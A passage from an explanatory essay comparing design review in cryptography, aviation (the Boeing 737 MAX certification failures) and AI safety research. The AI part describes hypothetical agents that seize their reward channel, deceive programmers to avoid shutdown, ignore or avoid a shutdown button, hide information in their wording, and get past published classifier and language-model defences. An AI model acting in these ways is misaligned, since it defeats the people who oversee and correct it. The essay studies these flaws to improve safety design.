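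Finally, review requires enough people who know how to attack designs. Cryptographers have trained such people for decades, but Soghoian warns that encryption still depends on volunteers and underfunded labs. AI could relieve the shortage, since a result like the one on HAWK takes roughly $100,000 and a week of work. It would help less if everyone used similar models that missed the same flaws. CIRG asked AI companies to publish their failed attacks as well as their successes, including what they tried and how much effort they spent on each system. Without those details, other cryptographers can't tell whether a system resisted a serious attack or was barely tested.

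## How aviation checks aircraft designs, and where the checks failed

Aircraft makers keep most of their design documents private, so strangers can't search them for flaws as they can with a published cipher. Aviation relies instead on several layers of checks, some by the maker and some by outsiders with legal powers. Over the five years to 2019, airliners worldwide had only about one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights.

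Two of those crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, involved nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft and killed all 346 people on board. In both, one faulty sensor caused the aircraft's software to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) examines how the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), approved the aircraft's flight control software. The FAA set up the review after the second 737 MAX crash, with experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. None of the team's FAA members had worked on the aircraft's approval. The team had about five months. It already knew which system to suspect, so its findings look more obvious than they would have before the crashes.

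### The layers of checking

The maker starts with a hazard assessment, in which its engineers list the ways each system could fail and judge how badly each failure would affect the aircraft. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure must be and the more checks the software needs. These are the customary requirements:

| Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Software objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
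|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 69 | 18 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | 5 |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 26 | 2 |

Aviation rules also forbid designs in which a single fault could cause a catastrophe, however rare the fault is. The checks therefore depend heavily on the first judgement of how bad a failure would be.

The software figures come from DO-178C, the standard that most makers follow to get aircraft software approved. Its objectives include checking that the requirements are consistent and that the code meets them. A check counts as independent if a suitable tool or anyone other than the person who produced the item does it, so a close colleague qualifies. This helps catch mistakes that authors overlook in their own work, but the colleague may have the same training and employer. Checking code against its requirements also can't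 reveal that the requirements are dangerous, as with the 737 MAX, whose software did what Boeing had specified.

Next, the regulator certifies the design if the maker shows that it meets the safety rules. For a new version of an old aircraft, the maker has to reassess only the parts it changed and the parts those changes affect. The Boeing 737 MAX was the twelfth new version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this procedure, but that it dealt poorly with the combined effect of many separate changes.

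The FAA delegates much of the certification work to the maker's own employees. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office overseeing it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. Some of the unit's members, known as authorised representatives, decide on the FAA's behalf whether a design complies, which makes them first-party reviewers with a regulator's duties. Most aviation authorities delegate this way, partly because the people who know an aircraft best usually work for its maker. The review team did not object to delegation, provided that the regulator supervises it properly.

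Once aircraft are flying, crews can report problems confidentially. NASA has run the main US system since 1976, with FAA money, because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the FAA, which could punish them. NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and the FAA usually waives penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation.

After a crash, a separate body investigates. In the United States, this is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which has been fully independent of the FAA's parent department since 1975. As the NTSB told the Senate in 2019, it neither writes operating standards nor certifies anything, so it has no approvals of its own to defend. But it can't order changes. The FAA must respond to its recommendations but may reject them.

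### What MCAS did and how Boeing changed it

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their shape and position tended to push the nose up in some conditions. This could raise the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle gets too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing therefore added a software function called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

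MCAS ran only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were retracted. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), pilots could stop or reverse it with switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after they let go of the switches, MCAS started again.

Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds. In March 2016, after flight tests showed poor behaviour near a stall, its managers approved a version that also worked at low speeds. The stabiliser has less effect when the aircraft is slow, so Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move it in one activation from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5.

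Boeing did not update its written safety assessment to cover the new version. Its engineers considered high speed the critical case and thought adding low speeds made no difference. They also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because they assumed the crew would fully correct the first before the next began.

The investigations differ on how much Boeing rechecked. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, concludes that Boeing failed to re-evaluate the system. But the NTSB found that pilots tried the new version in a simulator and left the hazard rating unchanged. Both accounts can be partly right, since the Joint Authorities team found no documented safety analysis of the later versions. The simulator session was also a poor substitute for that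 analysis because of what Boeing left out of the session.

### The single sensor

The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight. Boeing engineers did not consider MCAS new, partly because a military tanker based on the Boeing 767 already had a function of the same name, but the tanker's version compared two sensors.

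Boeing had analysed sensor failures for the whole aircraft, but only the combination it considered the worst, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives a false reading. Its engineers had already rated that combination catastrophic, so they did not revise the analysis when they added MCAS, and they never worked out what a single false reading would do with MCAS installed.

Invented numbers show why it was a mistake to rely on the worst case. If each sensor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on a flight, and the failures are independent, both will fail on 1 flight in 10 billion, but at least one will fail on about 1 flight in 50,000. A design can therefore be safe enough against a double failure, only because that is so rare, and still be far too dangerous when a single sensor fails.

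Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation "major" in normal flight and "hazardous" in less usual conditions. To meet the stricter limit for a hazardous failure, it multiplied two probabilities:

$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-7}$$

The calculation multiplies the chance that MCAS fails by the chance that the aircraft is already flying in unusual conditions. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the second figure came from guidance for choosing flight tests and was not meant for this calculation. Multiplying the two also requires the events to be independent. That is doubtful for a fault that pushes the nose down, because the fault can itself take the aircraft out of normal flight.

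### Four seconds to react

These ratings depended on the assumption that pilots would respond quickly to an unwanted activation. FAA guidance for test flights allowed one second to recognise a fault and three more to respond, and Boeing used the same four seconds in its design. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds the stabiliser would move just over one degree, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome.

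At the original limit, MCAS would have stopped by itself after just over two seconds. After the redesign, it could run for over nine seconds, so a pilot who responded slowly faced a much bigger problem. On both flights that crashed, the first activation ran for nine or ten seconds.

The Joint Authorities team found no study that supported the four-second figure, but it did find research that contradicted it. In FAA studies, private pilots sometimes took many minutes to recognise a fault, and a NASA study of working airline pilots also measured much longer reactions than the guidance assumed. Unlike a test pilot, an airline pilot on an ordinary flight does not know which fault is coming.

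Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator, but its engineers moved the stabiliser directly and did not simulate the faulty sensor that would cause the movement. A false sensor reading also sets off a stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The pilots in the simulator therefore faced a single clear symptom, while the crews of the aircraft that crashed had to recognise it among several misleading alarms.

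The day before the first crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. A third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit recognised what was happening, and the crew switched off power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely. The captain reported the alerts but did not mention switching off the motor, so the next crew did not know what had worked.

### What the FAA's reviewers knew

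Boeing had told some FAA staff about MCAS, but it spread the details over many documents and gave them to groups that had little contact with each other. The Joint Authorities team concluded that FAA engineers could not have learned from Boeing's certification documents which sensor signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser. Boeing did not update the certification plans when it extended MCAS to low speeds.

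The FAA also received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design. Boeing kept the assumptions behind the assessment in internal documents. It also didn't submit its analysis of multiple failures, although European regulators had recommended that it submit one. The FAA made matters worse by delegating the MCAS safety documents to Boeing after initially keeping responsibility for them.

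On 30 March 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign, the company asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that the officials who gave permission did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash, but it could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

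Some of this looks like poor communication and some looks deliberate. At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training. An authorised representative accepted the plan. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training, and Southwest had 200 on firm order. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that set training requirements. Prosecutors charged one of the pilots with fraud, but a jury acquitted him.

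The Joint Authorities team believed that more FAA involvement would probably have made the design safer. That is plausible but hard to verify. The FAA had only two technical staff for each Boeing programme, some of them new to the work, and very few specialists in how people interact with machines.

### Flaws people saw and flaws they missed

Boeing employees had noticed several of the problems years before the first crash.

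| Problem | Who noticed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A slow response to MCAS could be catastrophic | A test pilot, in a 2012 simulator session | Boeing recorded it in at least six internal documents but apparently never told the FAA |
| One bad sensor might set off MCAS | An authorised representative, in 2015 | Boeing kept the single sensor |
| MCAS could activate repeatedly | An authorised representative and an engineer, in 2016 | Colleagues dismissed the concern, and the representative did not tell the FAA |
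| The alert for disagreeing sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft | Boeing staff, in 2017 | Boeing planned to fix it in 2020 and did not tell the FAA or airlines until after the first crash |
| A bad sensor would set off MCAS and several alarms together | Apparently nobody | The simulator tests left out the alarms |

In the first of these findings, the test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond, but Boeing's notes also gave a typical reaction time of about four seconds. The simulator session therefore supported Boeing's assumption about an average pilot, but it also showed what could happen with a slow one. At least four authorised representatives knew the result. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, although the rules did not require Boeing to share it.

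Not everyone who noticed a problem understood how serious it was. The engineer who asked in 2016 whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue was told that it wasn't, except that a pilot fighting MCAS might end up with the stabiliser badly out of position, which is roughly what happened in both crashes.

More expertise would not have been enough to get these warnings to the regulator. Boeing instructed its representatives to try to settle a difficulty within the company before involving FAA specialists, and to submit a summary of any conversation with the FAA. In a 2016 survey of the representatives, 39% of those who replied said they felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. They depended on the company they were judging, much as the auditors in Gujarat depended on the factories that hired them. Warnings also failed to reach decision-makers inside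 Boeing. The chief project engineer who approved the redesign told investigators he had not known about the single sensor, the repeated activations or the 10-second test.

The combination of MCAS and the alarms is a better example of a flaw that an outsider might have found. The research on slow pilot reactions was already published, so an outsider would not have needed leaked information. A specialist in pilot behaviour could have asked what else a crew would see and hear when the sensor failed. At Boeing, each engineering team assessed the safety of its own system, so no team was responsible for asking this question.

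### What happened after the first crash

Nine days after the crash in Indonesia exposed the danger, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond if the stabiliser moved by itself. The order did not name MCAS. In December 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the software. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a fix.

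Confidential reporting also failed to prevent the second MAX crash, in Ethiopia. In November 2018, a US captain complained through the NASA system that the MAX manual was "almost criminally insufficient". Few people outside the system noticed the report until after the crash. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the crash, by which time China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

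In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA about the assumptions on how pilots recognise and respond to faults, and about making alerts easier to interpret when several sound at once. It left judging the pilots' actions to the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators leading the inquiries.

Indonesia's final report, in October 2019, listed nine contributing factors. They included the single sensor, the assumptions about pilots and the missing information in the manual, but also a badly calibrated replacement sensor and the previous crew's incomplete report. Ethiopia's final report, in December 2022, attributed the crash there to MCAS and an electrical fault in the sensor. US and French investigators agreed about MCAS but thought the report should have covered the crew's performance more fully. The NTSB also thought a bird had probably hit the sensor. Independent investigators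 can disagree about the facts, and each of these countries had an airline or a manufacturer with a stake in the findings.

Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors, activate only once for each high reading and leave the pilot enough control to overcome it. The FAA brought in an independent team to evaluate the redesign (FAA, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022) and allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020.

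### The 2020 reform and delegation since

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed some of the rules that had allowed MCAS to be approved. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, and how that system can fail. Before the FAA delegates decisions about a critical design feature, it must check the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. The FAA also approves new members of a manufacturer's certification unit, and the law forbids the manufacturer to interfere with their work.

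These rules address both kinds of failure by requiring makers to disclose what they know and the regulator to question assumptions that everyone shares. They do not change who pays the representatives. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the Act found that Boeing had reorganised its unit to protect members better, but that managers could still retaliate against them through pay and layoffs.

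The FAA has since returned some work to Boeing. In May 2025, it extended the company's authority to certify on its behalf by three years. That September, the FAA (2025) announced that Boeing could again issue airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the agency taking alternate weeks. In July 2026, the FAA (2026) gave Boeing responsibility for all of these certificates, after the two had reported similar findings for eight months.

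An airworthiness certificate covers one newly built aircraft, not the design, so it would not have stopped MCAS, which was part of the approved design of every MAX. It is more relevant to faulty assembly, such as the fault that let a panel blow off an Alaska Airlines MAX in January 2024. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that after that accident the FAA limited production to 38 MAX aircraft per month, and that it had raised the limit to 47 by the summer of 2026.

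The alternating weeks were a sensible test, similar to the repeat measurements in Gujarat. The results suggest that Boeing's staff were no more lenient than the FAA's during the comparison. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing results, and its behaviour could change now that the comparison is over. Both sets of inspectors could also have missed the same defects, which the comparison would not reveal.

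For new designs, the FAA now does more of the work itself. It approved the smaller MAX 7 in August 2026, after almost a decade of review. The FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts. It had also required changes to the flight-control software and the alerts. But in 2022, Congress had exempted the last MAX versions from a deadline for modern alerting systems in return for other improvements.

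### Cryptography and aviation compared

| | Cryptography | Aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | Rival designers and any other expert who is interested | The maker's staff, some of them acting for the regulator, and the regulator itself |
| Is there an intelligent adversary? | Yes, and the design must withstand it | Rarely; most checks concern faults, weather and human error |
| What is published | The full design and most attacks on it | Safety rules and accident reports, but few design documents |
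| When review happens | For years before adoption, and indefinitely afterwards | Mostly before approval, and again after incidents |
| Who pays | Mainly the reviewers' employers and research funders | The maker pays its own staff; taxpayers fund the regulator and investigators |
| Who can stop a design | The standards body can reject it, and users can refuse it | The regulator can refuse approval or ground the fleet |
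| How the field learns from failure | Experts publish attacks, and others check and improve them | Independent bodies investigate crashes, and crews report incidents confidentially |

Like ciphers, AI safety designs have intelligent adversaries: users who keep rewording a forbidden request, and possibly the model itself. Aviation's limits on failure rates are of little use against them. A fault that occurs once in a billion flight hours is tolerable because nobody is trying to cause it, but an attacker who finds the one prompt in a billion that defeats a safeguard can use it every time. AI developers can also let outsiders attack a system before release without endangering anyone, if they contain the tests properly.

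In other ways, AI safety designs are more like aircraft designs. The developer holds most of the evidence, faces commercial pressure, and often keeps changing the system after the first safety tests. A company that connects a model to new tools after testing it has made a change like Boeing's in March 2016, and the old assessment may no longer apply. Many AI safeguards also depend on a person noticing a problem and stepping in. Their designers need to measure how quickly people do this when they are busy, not expecting trouble, and getting other alerts.

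AI safety lacks some of the strengths of both fields. AI has few tests as clear as recovering a secret key, and no US regulator has to certify a model before its release as the FAA certifies an aircraft. Aviation has also had decades to learn from crashes. Investigators can use flight recorders to explain them, and regulators can ground the fleet. If an AI system escaped human control, its designers might have no comparable record and no way to shut the system down, so they would have to find the flaw in advance.

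## AI safety proposals and defences in which other researchers found flaws

Researchers can look for flaws in an AI safety design before anyone builds it by working out on paper what the system would do. Several well-known proposals have failed this check, but in most of these cases the critic had ties to the author or the author had already seen part of the problem.

### AIXI and its reward channel

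AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a mathematical description of an ideal general-purpose agent. No computer could run it. At each step the agent receives an observation $o$ and a reward $r$, and it chooses the action $a$ that leads to the highest expected total reward up to a final step $m$:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{o_t r_t} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[ r_t + \dots + r_m \right] \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

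The last sum is over every program $q$ that could have produced the agent's whole history. A program of $\ell$ bits gets a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so simple explanations count for more.

Hutter imagined that AIXI's creators would control its reward and use it to train the agent. Yudkowsky credits Nick Hay with pointing out that AIXI could earn more by taking control of the reward channel. AIXI maximizes expected total reward, and nothing in its formula depends on who sends the reward. Suppose the programmers give an average reward of 0.7 per step and the maximum is 1. Over a million steps, an obedient agent collects 700,000. An agent that spends the first 100,000 steps on a successful takeover, earning nothing in the meantime, and then gives itself the maximum reward at every step collects 900,000.

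Hay was only partly an outsider, since Yudkowsky describes him as a student of Hutter's who had spent a summer working with Yudkowsky and others. Hutter had also seen part of the problem himself. In his 2005 book on AIXI, he warned that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it, but he considered this a general problem with successful AI, not one specific to his design. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) later reviewed the arguments that agents like AIXI would seek power to control their own reward, and proposed a variant meant to lack that incentive.

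### Utility indifference

If an agent might try to seize its controls, one response is to make it not care whether people use them. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of misbehaviour. An AI that scores outcomes with a utility function $u$ would normally gain by disabling the detonator. Armstrong's solution was to adjust the score of every world $\omega$ in which the detonator fires:

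$$v(\omega) = u(\omega) - U(E_1) + U(E_0)$$

Among worlds that share a given history, $U(E_1)$ is the average score of those in which the detonator then fires, and $U(E_0)$ is the average score of those in which it doesn't. The adjustment makes the two averages equal. Armstrong proved that the agent would then make the same decisions whatever the chance of an explosion, at least until the detonator either fires or doesn't. He also warned that an AI able to rewrite itself might undermine the arrangement.

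Five years later he and three others wrote *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which showed how much remained unsolved. The paper listed five things a good shutdown design should achieve. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent the press, and have no incentive to cause it. Any new agents it builds should obey the button too. Otherwise, the agent should do its normal job.

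They first showed that a fixed reward for shutting down does not work. Suppose an agent expects a score of 100 if it keeps working, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the shutdown button. The agent can cut that chance to 10% by deceiving its programmers, but doing so lowers its score for normal work by 5 points. If the shutdown reward is 20 points, the agent averages 60 points by being honest and 87.5 by deceiving them. If the reward is 180 points, the agent gains by provoking people into pressing the button, perhaps by doing something harmful. In this simple example, setting the reward at exactly 100 removes both incentives, and Armstrong's method is a general way of finding that balance.

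But an agent that loses nothing when someone presses the button has no reason to maintain or repair it, or to install one in the agents it builds. Arbital's *Utility indifference* therefore treats wanting to preserve the button as a separate requirement.

Careless versions of the adjustment also create new incentives. For example, an agent with a lottery ticket could arrange for its button to be pressed whenever the ticket loses. If the compensation equals the average score in worlds without a press, the agent gets a winner's score even when it loses. Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal had been shown to meet all five conditions.

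### A robot that is unsure what people want

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, tried to give a robot a positive reason to leave its switch alone. They used what researchers now call an assistance game, in which a robot tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what it is. The robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or wait and let the person decide. If the person knows $U$ and blocks the action only when it is harmful, waiting is worth

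$$E[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(E[U], 0)$$

so waiting is never worse than the other two options. For example, if there is an 80% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 20% chance that it is worth −20, acting at once is worth 4 on average and waiting is worth 8. The robot benefits from the off switch because the person's decision tells it something it didn't know.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged the limits of this result. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off, so they also calculated how much human error the robot could tolerate under particular assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and judged the original assumptions typically unrealistic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had also left for future work the question of what happens if the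 robot's model of human preferences is wrong.

### Carey's counterexample

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, answered that question with a simple programming mistake. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) In Carey's game, the person knows a number $\theta$, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The robot knows those odds but not the number. It chooses between a risky action and a safe one, after hearing the person's advice. The true rewards are

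$$R(\text{risky}) = 2 - 52\theta \qquad\qquad R(\text{safe}) = 1$$

The risky action is therefore slightly better if $\theta = 0$ and disastrous if $\theta = 1$. The robot has these formulas right in 90% of cases. In the other 10%, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so the robot calculates the risky action's value as $2 + 52\theta$.

A correct robot pays attention to advice because the advice reveals $\theta$. The faulty robot values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so nothing the person says can change its choice. It is still uncertain about $\theta$, as the off-switch result requires, but the uncertainty does not affect its decision.

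In 5% of games, the robot is faulty and $\theta = 1$, and the person loses 50 points, which lowers the average by 2.5. The person can earn at most 2 points in each of the other 95% of games, which adds at most 1.9 to the average. The person therefore loses at least 0.6 points per game on average, whatever advice they give.

Carey then added a shutdown button and tried several ways of making it work.

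| Shutdown arrangement | What the faulty robot does | Best average score for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Robot decides whether to obey the button | Ignores it | Below 0 |
| Robot is hard-coded to obey | Shuts down | At least 0.9 |
| Hard-coded, but the robot can avoid the situation in which the button works | Avoids it | Below 0 |
| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a correct robot | 0 |
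| As above, with a simple form of utility indifference, and avoiding the button costs a little | Shuts down | At least 0.9 |
| Same, but avoiding the button gains a little | Avoids it | Below 0 |

The last two rows show a weakness in indifference. An agent that values both outcomes equally can be swayed by a tiny side benefit, such as reusing the button's parts. Carey considered letting the person break ties, but an agent that is always indifferent about shutdown would then defer to the person on every decision that affected shutdown, which defeats the purpose of making the agent autonomous.

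The theorem in *The Off-Switch Game* still holds under its assumption that the robot's beliefs are right. Carey objected that a shutdown button is meant for cases in which other safeguards have failed, so it should not depend on a flawless model of human values. The assumed mistake is also realistic. In 2019, OpenAI researchers reported that a bug had reversed the sign of the reward while they were training a language model from human feedback. The model learned to write the kind of text its raters had scored lowest, and the team was asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

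Three of the off-switch researchers had started on this problem before Carey's paper appeared. With Smitha Milli, they proposed that a robot should follow orders for a trial period and then check whether its model would have predicted them. If not, it should keep obeying. Carey found a gap in this too. If a robot treated two different actions as the same, its model would seem to predict the orders perfectly, and the robot could then choose the worse action every time.

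Carey received funding from MIRI and comments from Soares, so the criticism came from a group with its own approach to the shutdown problem. But anyone can check the result, as with attacks on ciphers by rival designers.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) presented what Nayebi called the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game. It gives the agent five separate goals, weighted so that deferring to people, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth and avoiding lasting side effects all outrank the task. Nayebi proved that this meets the conditions Soares and colleagues set, and that small errors in learning the goals cause only a limited risk of failure. But in the one-round version, the agent asks for approval whenever it can. This is close to the loss of autonomy that Carey wanted to avoid, though it may be a worthwhile trade-off.

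### Why formal statements make flaws easier to agree on

Researchers can work out what Carey's faulty robot would do without arguing about it, because the rewards are written down and the calculations are short. Yudkowsky considers AIXI the first design for general intelligence that a critic could show would kill everyone, with other researchers agreeing that the specification implied this. When a proposal is made only in words, its author can always reply that he meant something else. This is part of the problem with the compression example, where Yudkowsky's memory of the talk differs from the published paper.

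Stating a proposal formally also lets a critic isolate the assumption that fails. Carey kept nearly everything in the assistance game, changed one sign, and showed that the good behaviour disappeared. If the proposal had been an informal description of humble machines that listen to people, the same objection would have sounded like a difference in temperament.

People can agree on the mathematics but disagree about its importance. Hutter could accept that AIXI maximises reward and still regard manipulation as everyone's problem. A supporter of assistance games could accept Carey's numbers but say that ordinary testing would catch a reversed sign. A sound proof can also fail to cover the danger, as with Yudkowsky's password program.

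### When authors broke their own idea

The history of AI debate shows that authors can sometimes see the flaws in their own designs. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue about a question in front of a human judge. They hoped the judge could supervise systems with more knowledge than any person, because exposing the other's mistakes would help each debater win.

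Two years later, in *Debate update*, Christiano and Beth Barnes, who went on to found METR, reported on tests in which people played the debaters and argued about physics problems. Dishonest debaters avoided precise answers, so the team introduced a fixed structure of claims and objections. Dishonest debaters also used ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The team responded with cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent that was saved earlier in the debate and has no access to what was said afterwards.

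The team could not repair one flaw, the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can give a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can locate. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A debater could raise the same objection to an honest argument of the same length, so the judge can't tell the two apart. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one error, a judge who checks 10 steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it.

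Barnes and Christiano illustrated this with a very large number known not to be prime, but whose factors nobody has found. A dishonest debater picks a value $X$ and claims that the number has no prime factor below $X$ and none above it. At least one claim must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one is false could also factor the number.

The original proof showed that debate could settle an enormous class of problems with a judge of limited ability, but it relied on the unrealistic assumption that the debaters had unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, people can trust only arguments that are small enough to check within the debaters' own computing limits, or that still hold despite a few errors. They noted that Irving and others had raised the general problem years earlier. Researchers have since designed a form of debate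 that reduces the problem in theory.

It probably helped that the tests assigned someone to win with the wrong answer. A dishonest debater who found a new trick won the round, and the others could see that the trick had worked, so the authors did not have to rely on willpower to overcome their own reluctance to look for flaws.

### Building and breaking in turns

Christiano made this division of labour a standard method at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit he founded. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond by choosing plans whose predicted camera footage looks good to people. It might choose a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake. The problem is how to train the AI to report what it knows about the diamond, even when the cameras show nothing wrong.

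In each round, a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation in which it might fail. The builder says what the AI should learn in that situation, and the breaker describes something bad it could learn instead. The builder may then argue that the breaker's story is inconsistent. If the story is consistent, the builder has to start again.

The builder first proposed training the AI on questions that people can answer confidently, hoping it would stay honest on harder ones. The breaker replied that the AI could learn to predict what a person would say after watching the footage. Such an AI would answer perfectly throughout training but give wrong answers as soon as a plan fooled the person.

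To win, the breaker must describe a possible scenario, however unlikely, in which the AI understood the question, gave a clearly wrong answer and knew that it was wrong. Much like a cryptographer's definition of a break, this standard stops the builder from dismissing a failure as far-fetched, but it may also eliminate methods that would work in practice. Under ARC's rules a valid objection ends the round, so the builder cannot ignore the breaker as colleagues could ignore the devil's advocates in Nemeth's experiments.

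In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to propose methods for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a method that handled all the counterexamples ARC had listed. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that ARC received 30 proposals from 25 people in the first batch and awarded eight of them a total of $70,000. By the end, ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*.

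ARC described further counterexamples to all the main families of prize-winning proposals. For example, many entrants suggested rewarding an AI for answers that help a second AI, reasoning that honest answers carry the most useful information. ARC replied that the first AI could hide information in its choice of words. Some entrants had anticipated this and restricted the wording, so ARC imagined an AI that hides information in claims nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

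The Alignment Research Center (ARC) found some ideas and counterexamples in the contest entries that were new to it, but most entries explored approaches it had already considered, and it had underestimated how similar they would be. By capture-recapture reasoning, so much overlap could mean that ARC had already found most of the promising ideas, or that it had found only the easy ones. The winners included several established AI safety researchers, who may have found the same ideas easy to think of as ARC did. Outsiders mainly proposed designs for ARC to review, so the contest is weak evidence of how many flaws they would have found in one of ARC's own designs.

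### Re-tests of defences for image classifiers

A safety proposal that exists only on paper can fail because of a situation that may never arise. Defences for working AI systems allow a more direct comparison between the authors' results and those of outsiders, because the authors publish measurements that other people can repeat.

A change too small for people to notice can make an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, label a picture as something completely different. Hundreds of papers have proposed defences. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-tested ten methods of detecting altered pictures in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). With Anish Athalye, they examined nine more defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues tested another 13 in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*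 (2020).

| Re-test | Defences tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 | All failed: five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only with simple pictures |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 | Six failed completely and one partly |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 | All failed |

The authors' own tests had been too weak, for reasons that changed over time. They had tested many of the detection methods in the 2017 study only against attacks that were not designed to evade the defence, and some only on small, simple images such as handwritten digits.

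The main problem in 2018 was that seven of the nine defences interfered with standard testing tools. The tools stopped finding harmful changes, and the authors took this as evidence that few remained, but the classifiers were nearly as vulnerable as before.

By 2020 researchers knew that they were supposed to design attacks against their own defences. Tramèr and colleagues studied 13 defences from peer-reviewed papers and broke all of them. Most of the authors had tried to attack their own defences and had published the results, but Tramèr and colleagues found these attempts incomplete. Often the authors had adjusted an existing attack when their defence required a new one, or had tested only part of the system. This is the closest thing in AI to a test of Yudkowsky's claim about authors who sincerely resolve to attack their own work.

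However, Carlini worked on all three re-tests, and his co-authors were also specialists in attacks, so their success may be due mostly to skill rather than to being outsiders. Someone who has broken 20 defences knows where to look in the next one, and might find the flaws in their own defence just as quickly. One of the two defences that held up in 2018 supports this explanation. It came from Aleksander Madry's group at MIT, which had built a strong attack into the training process. Madry later joined Tramèr and Carlini for the 2020 re-test.

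Defences for language models have a similar record. In 2025, Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested 12 published defences and got past all of them, most in over 90% of attempts. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

### Which flaws reach the record

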